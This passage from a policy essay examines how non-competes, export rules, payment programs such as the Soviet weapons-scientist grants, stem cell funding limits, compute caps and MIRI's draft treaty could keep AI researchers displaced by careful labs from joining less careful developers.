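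DeepMind presumably uses these clauses for commercial reasons, but they show what a waiting period could do for a lab that restrains itself for safety. Unlike a no-poach pact, garden leave takes people out of capability work. If 100 experienced researchers a year leave a lab for competitors, a twelve-month wait would keep about 100 of them idle at any time, and a six-month wait about 50. At $1 million each, the longer wait would cost the lab $100 million a year.

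A delay also makes researchers' knowledge less valuable, by an amount that depends on how far behind the new employer is. A rival four months behind would have caught up with most of what a departing researcher knows by the end of a six-month wait. But if the rival is 18 months behind, a researcher who has waited twelve months still knows methods it would need another six months to discover, so a third of the original advantage remains. Waiting periods therefore protect a lab best against its closest competitors and do less to keep knowledge from developers that are far behind, several of which have very poor safety grades.

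Good research judgment lasts longer than knowledge of particular methods. Someone who can tell which experiments are worth running will probably still be able to after a year away from a lab, although the absence may weaken that judgment somewhat.

### Whether waiting periods put people off

A researcher who expects to change jobs every couple of years may not want to join a lab that makes people wait a year between jobs. Jasjit Singh, who coauthored the Michigan study, asked in INSEAD Knowledge whether non-competes might stop companies from attracting the best people. If they do, researchers deterred by a careful lab's non-compete may go to a less careful lab, and they count as displaced just as rejected applicants do.

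Even if a waiting period deterred only a few applicants, the added risk could outweigh the benefit of delaying leavers. Suppose again that a researcher is half as productive at the less careful developer (q = 0.5) and that work there is four times as risky (k = 4). A year of their work then adds 2 units of risk there, compared with 1 at the careful lab. Making a leaver wait twelve months prevents those 2 units once. An applicant who joins the less careful developer to avoid the clause, and would otherwise have spent four years at the careful lab, adds 1 extra unit a year, or 4 in total. Losing one such applicant therefore cancels the benefit of making two leavers wait. If the careful lab fills the vacancy, the added risk is even higher, unless the replacement came from an equally careless developer.

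Ordinary companies may avoid much of this problem by mentioning the clause late. In a survey of engineers that Marx and colleagues cite, 70% of those asked to sign a non-compete first heard about it after accepting the job. A famous AI lab can't rely on that because, after all the publicity about DeepMind, most applicants will know to ask.

The available figures don't show whether DeepMind's clauses work. Nolan reports that 78% of the people DeepMind had hired over the previous two years were still there, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic kept 80%, even though most of its staff are in California, where it can't enforce non-competes, so something other than the clauses might explain DeepMind's lead over OpenAI and Meta. Engineers were also far more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, despite the clauses. DeepMind employs many people in California too,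 so comparing its London and Californian staff would be more informative.

DeepMind's clauses may also delay more moves to safer labs than to less safe ones. More of its recent leavers went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have better safety grades than DeepMind, than to Meta, which has a worse one. Only a lab near the top of the ranking can assume that most of its leavers will join a less safe lab. Even that lab could waive the clause for people going to a university, a government institute or a safety organization.

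### Britain's plans to restrict non-competes

The British government may soon limit these clauses. In November 2025, the Department for Business and Trade's *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) asked for views on several options. DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts* lists them as a limit on length (for example, three months), a complete ban, a ban for people who earn less than a certain amount, and that ban combined with a time limit for higher earners. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition regulator, favored the combination. DeepMind's researchers would almost certainly earn more than any threshold, so under that option only the time limit would affect them.

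Start-ups then pressed for more. *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) describes an open letter in which 22 founders and executives called for limits on garden leave and long notice periods as well as non-competes. They feared that companies would otherwise replace one restriction with another. They also called mobility "a classic collective action problem", because no company wants to give up its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs. The signatories included people from several AI start-ups, one of which, Inherent, was founded by former DeepMind employees, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

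On October 9, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses, but *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no detail about how the legislation would work. Financial and consulting lobby groups quickly urged the government to reform the clauses rather than abolish them, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026). The Budget later that month didn't make the plan much clearer, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

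A ban on non-competes alone might change little at DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to rely more on garden leave, which they can write into a contract as a long notice period. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods. If the government restricts everything the start-ups object to, a British lab that wanted to delay departing staff from starting elsewhere for safety reasons would be in much the same position as a Californian one.

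Most arguments in this debate are about economic growth, and the founders may well be right that these restrictions hurt it. But the restrictions also keep experienced researchers away from new companies, some of which have no safety record. Someone worried about fast AI progress could therefore want to keep them even if they are bad for the British economy. They are a blunt way to slow AI research, though, because most of the people they affect, such as bankers, consultants and hairdressers, have nothing to do with AI.

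### The American rule on work for Chinese chipmakers

A government can also restrict what people do after they leave the country. In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on chip technology for China, and one part of the new rules applied to individuals. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a "US person" needed a license to supply or service items for a factory in China, or to help somebody else do so, if they knew the factory would use the items to develop or make certain advanced chips. The rule applied even to items outside the reach of US export law, so a company couldn't avoid it by buying everything from other countries.

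The term "US person" covers American citizens, green card holders and foreigners who live in the United States, according to an analysis in Semiconductor Digest. The government defined advanced chips as processors made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or better, working memory at 18 nanometers or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers (Covington, 2022).

Many people in the Chinese chip industry had studied or worked in America, become US citizens and then gone back. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of executives, some of whom might have to choose between their job and their citizenship. According to Mezha.Media, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, and six of its other top managers and researchers were US citizens. Pandaily reported that at least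 four executives at Piotech, another equipment maker, also held US citizenship.

Some of these people resigned. The analysis in Semiconductor Digest describes a wave of American workers withdrawing from Chinese projects once the rule took effect. Others gave up their citizenship to stay, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*. By 2025 AMEC's filings listed Yin as a Chinese citizen.

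The disruption was smaller than people first feared. TechSpot reported that the government let some Americans keep working. An analysis from WITA, a trade-policy association, called the restrictions on people unprecedented, but said it was wrong to claim that every US person in the Chinese chip industry had to resign. Nobody seems to have counted how many resigned, got a license or changed citizenship.

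When an engineer resigns and returns to America, leakage falls because the Chinese chipmaker loses that engineer's work, at least until it finds a replacement. An executive who renounces citizenship keeps doing the same work, and the United States permanently loses its legal hold over that person. Senior people with large shareholdings in a Chinese company have the strongest reason to renounce, so the rule may be least effective at restraining the most important people.

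### Extending the rule to AI research

American politicians have proposed similar limits for AI. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill from 2024, would have let the government require US persons to get a license before working with foreigners on certain AI systems. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to bar US persons from advancing AI capabilities in China. Both bills were mainly about national security and competition with China, but a similar law could support hiring restraint by stopping displaced researchers from joining Chinese developers.

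A limit that follows the person is attractive mainly for its broad coverage. It applies to any employer in the named country, including a start-up that doesn't exist yet, and it can cover someone living in California who works remotely for a Chinese company. It can also last longer than any waiting period.

A limit on working abroad would be harder to define for AI than for chips. An engineer usually knows whether a factory makes 14-nanometer chips, but a researcher who improves a training method may not know what size of model it will be used for. The law could set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, but this would exempt small experiments, which often produce good ideas.

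A bigger gap is that a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa generally stops being a US person after moving home. An AI law that used the same definition would bind people who have settled in America but exempt many of those most likely to go to China. It would also give foreign researchers a reason not to take a green card or citizenship, since either would limit which jobs they could take later.

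The rule also would not affect moves between American companies, and most people who leave an American lab seem to go to another American company. Someone displaced from Anthropic could still join xAI, which has a worse safety grade than some Chinese developers. A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is, although people who worry mainly about the Chinese government getting powerful AI would still base the rule on nationality.

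A small number of angry or frightened researchers could cancel the gain. Sheehan and Zhuang's study found a rate at which roughly 17 of every 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States go to China each year. If a third of those 17 are citizens or permanent residents, and the rule stops them all, it prevents about six moves a year. If it also leads more than six others out of the 1,000 to go home before they settle, or more than six talented students to stay in China, it sends more people to Chinese employers than it keeps away from them. The one-third is a guess, and some of those who stay away would never have worked on frontier AI. But the margin is small, and many researchers of Chinese origin would take the rule as a sign that America doesn't trust them.

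The physicist Yao Shunyu cited Anthropic's statements about China as a substantial part of the reason for leaving. A law limiting where researchers can work would probably offend many more people than those statements did.

### China's limits on travel

China has reportedly gone further by restricting travel by its own AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain executives to gain leverage over China. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel freely and that DeepSeek's parent company held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it isn't clear how many people these limits affect or how strictly they are enforced.

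Withholding passports is a very effective way for a government to stop researchers from leaving. Someone without a passport can't join a foreign lab in person, whatever it offers. But this also keeps people at developers with very low safety grades, including DeepSeek, when some might have moved to more careful ones. Researchers who can't travel also have fewer chances to discuss safety with people at foreign labs.

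The limits might also unintentionally reduce the number of researchers who leave America. Chinese researchers in San Francisco who are thinking of going home have to consider whether they could leave again. A few news stories about confiscated passports could deter some of them from going, even without any American law.

Confiscating passports is still a bad model for anyone else. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to leave any country, and a government that can stop AI researchers from leaving can do the same to its critics. The American rule is milder, because people can travel, apply for a license or take a different job, but it is much more restrictive than DeepMind's non-compete. A DeepMind researcher signed a contract, waits at most a year and is paid during that time. An American engineer in Shanghai never agreed to the rule, received no compensation and was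 given no end date.

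## Paying researchers to stay or to do other work

Non-competes and export rules forbid researchers from taking certain jobs. A lab or government could also outbid the employers offering those jobs. The lab would cut its capability work, as it would under a hiring cap, but offer everyone affected a well-paid alternative, such as a safety post or a year of paid leave. Governments similarly give free carbon allowances to factories that might otherwise move abroad.

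In theory, these payments prevent displacement altogether. Suppose again that careful labs cut 9 capability jobs, and that without payments less careful developers would hire 4 extra people and 5 people would leave the field. If the labs instead give all 9 people other jobs at the market rate, market pay doesn't fall and less careful developers hire nobody extra. At q = 0.5 and k = 4, risk falls by 1 unit per job cut instead of 0.11, even if the people who stay do nothing useful.

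The drawback is that someone has to pay all 9, including the equivalent of 5 people who would have left the field anyway.

### The Soviet weapons scientists

Western governments tried this on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many of them lost their work or much of their pay. By early 1992, the United States and other countries feared that some would sell their expertise to terrorists or to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

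That year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Its main aim, according to the *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1994), was to offer weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". The center began funding research in 1994, and a sister center in Kyiv followed a year later.

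A team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as developing an anticancer drug or making nuclear reactors safer. If their own government approved, the foreign funders decided whether to pay for it. American reviewers generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team, and they rejected work with obvious military uses. They turned down a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. The centers paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

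This was cheap. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* put total research grants at $569 million by the end of 2017, spread over more than 76,000 scientists, or about $7,500 each. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

But most of the work was part-time. In 2000, three quarters of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and only about 3% for 200 days or more. The agreements let them spend the rest of their time on their institutes' other research, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons, and auditors had no right to check what they did in that time. The centers therefore gave people a reason not to sell their skills abroad, but didn't require them to stop weapons work at home. A careful AI lab that copied this arrangement might pay people to do safety research two days a week and let them build its next model on the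 other three. That could keep them from joining a competitor, but it would slow the lab much less than moving them to safety research full-time.

### Whether the payments worked

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes whether they would consider working in rogue states. Half of the scientists had received Western grants. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, 21% were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest.

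Ball concluded that the programs work. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but the grants may not have caused it. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have Western contacts and better prospects, so they might never have wanted to move to North Korea. It would be fairer to compare winners with failed applicants, who also wanted Western money. But failed applicants made up only 12% of the sample, and the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied.

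The survey also missed scientists at the institutes of Russia's atomic energy ministry, which refused access. They included many of the nuclear weapons experts the West was most worried about. Among the scientists the survey reached, those who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. The State Department's own science center program paid for the survey, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the results.

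Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, separates cause from effect much better, though the grants went to a different group. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 28,000 scientists doing basic research. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles in leading journals since 1988. An applicant with two recent articles would therefore qualify if the third was from 1988 but not if it was from 1987. Scientists just on either side of the cutoff were probably very similar in other respects, so later differences between them should mostly reflect the grants.

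In Ganguli's 2011 working paper, 55% of scientists just above the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, compared with 50% just below it. The gap is small, but many eligible scientists never applied, so the share with a grant was only about 15 percentage points higher above the cutoff than below it. If the grants produced the whole gap, each one raised the recipient's chance of still publishing by about 40 percentage points, though the margin of error is very wide. The published article confirms that the grants kept people in science and more than doubled the number of papers that recipients near the cutoff wrote.

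Outside Moscow, the grants had a large effect on whether people stayed in science, but Ganguli detected no effect in Moscow, probably because scientists there had better-paid jobs to go to and other sources of funding. AI researchers have even better alternatives than Moscow's physicists did, so a modest grant would probably do little to persuade them to stay.

The results on emigration are mixed. Among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, a grant appeared to reduce the chance of moving abroad by 32 percentage points. That estimate is hard to believe, since only about 10% of scientists just below the grant cutoff emigrated. Soros also gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 to share among their teams, which made the leaders about 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive enough for foreign institutions to want them.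 A lab that pays people to stay at the forefront of AI research might likewise keep them attractive to its competitors.

Neither study measured how many scientists went to work for hostile states. Ball and Gerber asked about willingness, and most people who say they would consider a move never make it. Ganguli tracked actual careers, but the scientists weren't selected for weapons expertise, and emigrants mostly went to countries such as the United States and Israel. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former institute director wrote in a memoir about offering to work for the Chinese embassy in 1992. The payments may have prevented many such deals or very few.

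### What a lab or funder could offer

A safety post inside the same lab is the easiest alternative to arrange. The researcher keeps their colleagues, access to computing power and unvested shares, and the lab keeps the researcher's knowledge. Anthropic's transfers of engineers to security and safety work show that a lab can do this quickly, though it can also quickly move people back. Some capability researchers would be bored by safety work or bad at it, and a lab that pushes them into it may lose them to a competitor after all.

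A lab that offers paid leave doesn't have to find other work for its researchers, but the offer may attract the wrong people. Google DeepMind's garden leave binds staff who have already decided to go. Voluntary leave would most likely attract people who are tired or want time with their families, and they probably weren't about to join xAI. Someone eager to build more powerful models will find a year off unappealing at any salary, and can end it by accepting another job. To discourage early departures, a lab could pay much of the money as a bonus at the end of the year.

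Public institutes and universities may suit people who miss publishing or dislike building products. A lab can also sponsor jobs there for people it has never employed, including applicants it rejects because of a hiring cap. Few public employers can match a frontier lab's pay, so someone would have to top up the salaries. If the lab does this, any institute that tests its models will have a conflict of interest. Having a shared fund or a government pay instead could reduce that conflict.

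A researcher in a university post can still spread expertise by teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that former Soviet weapons expertise was increasingly spreading through the training of foreign specialists at local institutions, without the experts emigrating. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. Similarly, an AI professor whose doctoral students all join less careful developers could help those developers more than by joining one. A funder could limit this by paying for research posts without teaching, though the universities might object.

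### What it would cost

OpenAI's British subsidiary gives a rough idea of current pay. It spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (about $3 million at $1.30 to the pound), according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Not all of the staff were researchers, so the average for researchers may be higher. Wages made up only about £87 million of the total, and share awards about £168 million, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (Eastmoney, 2026).

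The table shows the annual cost of paying 1,000 researchers. For comparison, OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

| Annual pay per researcher | Basis | Total cost | Share of OpenAI's 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Average wages at OpenAI's UK arm, without shares | $1 billion | 3% |
| $3 million | Average staff cost at the same company, with shares | $3 billion | 9% |
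| $5 million | Pay for standout researchers in early 2025 | $5 billion | 15% |

A lab that moves its own people to safety work needs no extra money for their salaries, but it gives up their capability work and whatever revenue that would have produced. An outside funder has to find the full $3 billion to cover 1,000 people for one year. That is more than five times what the Moscow center paid in research grants in its first 24 years. The Soviet program was cheap because $22 a day was a very good income in Russia, whereas AI researchers are already among the best-paid employees in the world.

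Preventing one move to a less careful developer costs more than funding one post. If the leakage rate is 0.44, each $3 million post prevents 0.44 moves, so preventing one costs about $6.8 million a year. If researchers rarely leave the field and the leakage rate is 0.74, the cost falls to about $4 million. Payments are therefore better value when the leakage rate is high, which is also when unpaid restraint would work worst.

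### Objections and replies

Money may not be enough for researchers who care mainly about computing power, but a lab could give its safety researchers plenty of that too. Salaries make up very roughly a third of the cost of training models, so a researcher who costs $3 million might need another $6 million of computing power to work at the usual scale. For 1,000 researchers, pay and computing power would total $9 billion, or about 26% of OpenAI's spending in 2025. A lab could move chips from its capability teams along with the people who used them. If it moved only the people, those who remained would have more computing power each, and capability work would slow less than in proportion to the number of people moved. A public institute would have to buy or rent all of its computing power, so the need for it is a much stronger objection to public posts than to posts inside a lab.

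Safety work can also advance capabilities, as it did with the training method behind ChatGPT. But some spillover is tolerable if the researcher would otherwise move to a less careful developer. In the example with 9 jobs, each unpaid cut adds 0.89 units of risk at less careful developers. A safety post would therefore have to advance capabilities 89% as much as the old job to be as bad as an unpaid cut, even if the safety work had no value in itself. With a leakage rate of 0.17, the threshold falls to about a third, which some kinds of safety research could well exceed.

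A funder could screen out the worst cases, as the American reviewers did with the satellite rocket. Screening would be harder in AI, where safety and capability work overlap. The reviewers had a similar difficulty in biology, where defensive and offensive research are hard to tell apart.

Generous payments might also draw more people into the field. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found signs of this in a sister program run by the US Energy Department. Of about 6,450 people paid on 97 projects, more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The Energy Department later reviewed the payments and told Congress that the program still served the goal of stopping the spread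 of weapons expertise.

For AI, the effect on recruitment should be small at first. If the payments raised pay across the field by 10%, the estimates for American inventors imply that the number of researchers would grow by about 1% from one year to the next, and by up to 3% over a decade. Students respond more strongly, so a program that ran for many years could draw many people into the field in the hope of being paid not to build AI. A funder can reduce this incentive by limiting eligibility to people who were doing capability work before it announced the program. Soros's rule worked similarly, because most of the articles that counted had appeared before anyone knew about the grants.

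One practical problem is working out who would really have left. The State Department couldn't verify that the scientists it paid had weapons expertise, and relied on their governments to certify it. If we take Ball and Gerber's figures at face value, 100 grants reduced the number of people willing to work for a hostile state from 25 to 12, so it took about eight grants to change one person's mind. AI researchers who had just lost their posts would be much more likely to join a competitor than the average Russian scientist was to move to Iran, so fewer payments should be wasted. But a funder that asked for proof of a rival's offer would encourage every researcher to seek one.

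When researchers are easy to replace, though, the effect of the payments depends more on how many researchers they keep off the market than on which ones. Suppose a funder knows which 4 of the 9 people would have joined less careful developers, and pays only those 4. The developers still want to hire, and the other 5 researchers are still looking for work. At the same leakage rate, about 2 of the 5 take the vacant jobs. The payments have therefore prevented about 2 moves, the same number as if the funder had paid any other 4.

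This reasoning fails for people whom nobody can replace, such as a future founder of a major developer. They are also the hardest to pay off. A safety post probably could not compete with the funding David Silver attracted for a new company.

A funder also has to decide when to stop. Soros saw the grants as a stopgap until others provided lasting support, but Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants. The Energy Department, by contrast, had no plan in 2007 for ending its program, even though a senior Russian official told the auditors that Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help.

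Russia's recovery eventually gave many scientists a reason to stay without foreign money. AI researchers have no comparable prospect, because less careful developers will probably want to hire them for as long as the race continues. If the payments ended after two years, having cost $6 billion, all 1,000 researchers could look for capability work again at once, including those who would otherwise have left the field. Those who had spent the two years on leave would have outdated knowledge, but those in safety posts at a frontier lab would have kept up with its methods and could be nearly as valuable to a competitor as when they stopped capability work.

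## Rules for every developer, and limits on computing power instead of people

A national law that limited hiring at every American developer would end most displacement within the United States. A researcher whom Anthropic turned away could join xAI only if xAI had room under its own limit. But developers abroad could still hire, and they could offer lower salaries because the law would push down researchers' pay.

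Suppose American developers employ 800 of the world's 1,000 AI researchers and foreign developers employ the other 200. With the elasticities from the first worked cases (ε = 1 and η = 0.5), the leakage rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. If researchers leave the field as rarely as American inventors did (η = 0.14), the rate rises to 59%. This exceeds the break-even rate of 50% for q = 0.5 and k = 4, so even a law covering four fifths of the field could backfire. Both rates are probably too high, because the formula treats the world as a single labor market and many people won't move abroad for a job. Some foreign developers may also be at least as careful as American ones.

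### The limit on stem cell funding

The United States once unilaterally restricted a fast-moving field of research, and economists later measured the effects. In 1998 scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them usually meant destroying an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. The limit mattered a great deal because the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities. Scientists could still work on new cell lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded.

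Many people feared that the scientists would emigrate. In late 2005, Aaron Levine of Princeton University surveyed stem cell scientists in the United States, and a few months later he surveyed biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that 34% of lead scientists in stem cell research expected to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields.

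Levine covered job offers in a second article, *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). According to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), lead stem cell scientists were 5.3 times more likely than their counterparts in other fields to have had a foreign job offer in the past year. About 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer. But 34% of offers to stem cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11% in the other fields. California voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

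Scientists who received offers did not necessarily move, and those in an exciting new field would have received more offers anyway. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists replied, and those who were angry about the policy may have been more likely to reply. The addresses on scientists' published papers show only a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, which could be chance.

American research suffered more clearly. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how many later papers from the US and from other countries cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists discovered it at about the same time, and the policy didn't affect it. Comparing the two fields shows how far American stem cell research fell behind research elsewhere, after allowing for the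 general spread of science to other countries.

| Period | Change in US output relative to other countries |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the policy was still in force. The top 25 American universities lost on average about a third of their expected output, but had almost fully recovered by the end. Other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only partly. Furman and colleagues think the elite universities did better because they could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

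Foreign partners also helped American scientists keep publishing. Papers written entirely by Americans declined the most, while papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then held up. A count of emigrants would miss this leakage because the American scientists stayed at home. An AI researcher under a national hiring limit could similarly stay in California and advise a foreign developer, unless the law also forbade that.

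The study measures the gap between the US and other countries, which would widen whether American labs did less or foreign labs did more, so it doesn't give a leakage rate. The policy was also much weaker than a law on hiring would be, since it closed off one source of money and left the research legal. Frontier AI labs run on private money, so a similar funding limit would barely affect them, while a binding law would be harder to get around.

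Still, the stem cell policy had its largest effect in the first three years, before scientists had found other money and partners, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to gain a year or two. The later recovery also suggests that a national restraint with gaps will weaken, and that the richest institutions will escape it first.

### Limiting computing power

A government could limit computing power instead of hiring. It could cap the number of chips each developer uses or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a single training run.

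Either rule makes an extra researcher less useful to a lab if it leaves that person with fewer or smaller experiments to run. The earlier estimates of q imply that halving the computing power per researcher would cut an extra researcher's contribution by 15% to 100%, depending on how easily people and chips can replace each other. All the covered labs want fewer extra researchers at once, so they bid less for them. A researcher frustrated by the limit gains nothing by moving to another covered lab, where the same limit applies. This is a big advantage over a pay cap at one lab, which researchers can escape by moving to another.

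However, a limit on computing power could intensify the competition for staff if researchers can easily substitute for chips. A lab determined to reach some level of capability by a certain date might then hire more researchers to make up for the missing chips, although progress would probably still be slower than without the limit.

The form of the limit also matters. If a law allows every developer 100,000 chips, a lab with 1,000 researchers has 100 chips per researcher, while a lab with 250 researchers has 400. Researchers who want to run large experiments then have a reason to join the smaller lab, which may be less careful. They could also found a new company and get a new allowance. Dividing a fixed national total among developers, as emissions trading schemes do with permits, would at least stop new companies from raising that total.

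A cap on the size of training runs avoids this problem, since no covered lab could offer a larger run than any other. But it leaves labs' chips free for other work. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining probably gained only a few days, because its other research continued.

Developers outside the rule remain a problem under both versions because, as with a hiring cap, lower pay lets them hire more people. But they also need chips, which governments can withhold more easily than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which few companies can make.

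Suppose export controls leave an uncovered developer with a tenth of the computing power per researcher that a covered lab has. At k = 4, if people and chips are easy to substitute (σ = 2.58), the break-even leakage rate is the 39% calculated earlier. If σ is 1, the break-even rate is above 100%, so displacement can't cancel the benefit. A limit on computing power therefore addresses displacement much better when combined with controls on where chips go.

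### Research that needs few chips

Chip limits do less to restrain people who work on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years under a fixed limit, developers could build models that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. Progress can also jump, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

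A limit on computing power would probably push more researchers toward this work, because it would be the main way left to improve a model. They could do it without changing employers, so a count of moves between developers would miss most of this shift. A university or a small start-up below the threshold would suit those who did move nearly as well as a frontier lab.

Better algorithms also spread easily. If a researcher at a careful lab finds a way to halve the computation needed for training and publishes it, every developer can do twice as much training with the same computing power, whether or not the limit applies to them. The risk ratio k compares employers, so it is a poor guide to the danger of work that spreads among them.

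AI agents make this harder to control. Scher and colleagues designed their limits mainly for training, and warned that governments would also have to control the use of existing models if those models could do much of the work of developing new ones. OpenAI's automated research intern still needs human direction, but it suggests that this is already at least partly true. A rule that stopped large training runs but let labs run thousands of research agents would still allow a lot of capability work.

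### A draft agreement that covers chips and research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft is the most detailed attempt to deal with both chips and researchers. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country.

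They argue that anything narrower would fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. This resembles the finding that carbon leakage shrinks as coalitions grow, except that here the gain from a narrow coalition is temporary.

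The draft sets two thresholds for training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily. Within 120 days, governments would have to make sure that every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) was in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper limit, so people with small unmonitored clusters couldn't easily do a banned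 run.

The draft would restrict researchers more than any hiring cap. Governments would ban research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or helps people evade the monitoring. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, few enough for governments to keep track of. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest somebody had done banned research.

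This rule applies to the work, whoever the employer is. A researcher who left Anthropic couldn't legally do the same work at xAI, at DeepSeek or alone at home, as long as the relevant countries had joined. On paper, that eliminates displacement among members. It would also put many highly skilled people out of their usual work at the same time, as the Soviet collapse did, and any country that stayed outside would have a good reason to recruit them. The draft mainly guards against that by denying such countries chips. Paying the researchers to do something else would help, and would cost less if market pay had collapsed.

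### Objections about enforcement and power

The first objection is that countries would cheat. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that large data centers could be found. Those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents use too much power and space to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They rely on sales records, inspections and informants to find the rest, and hope that later chips will have built-in monitoring, which could take two to five years to develop.

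Research is much harder to police than chips, since people can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few machines. The chip limits also depend on the research ban, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. By then governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

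They reply that the ban doesn't have to be perfect. If it discourages most qualified people and keeps them from publishing or working in large teams, progress should slow a lot. That seems plausible for open research, but less so for a secret government program, which could recruit a few hundred good people and give them chips and legal protection. The draft therefore seems more likely to stop companies than to stop a state that has decided to cheat.

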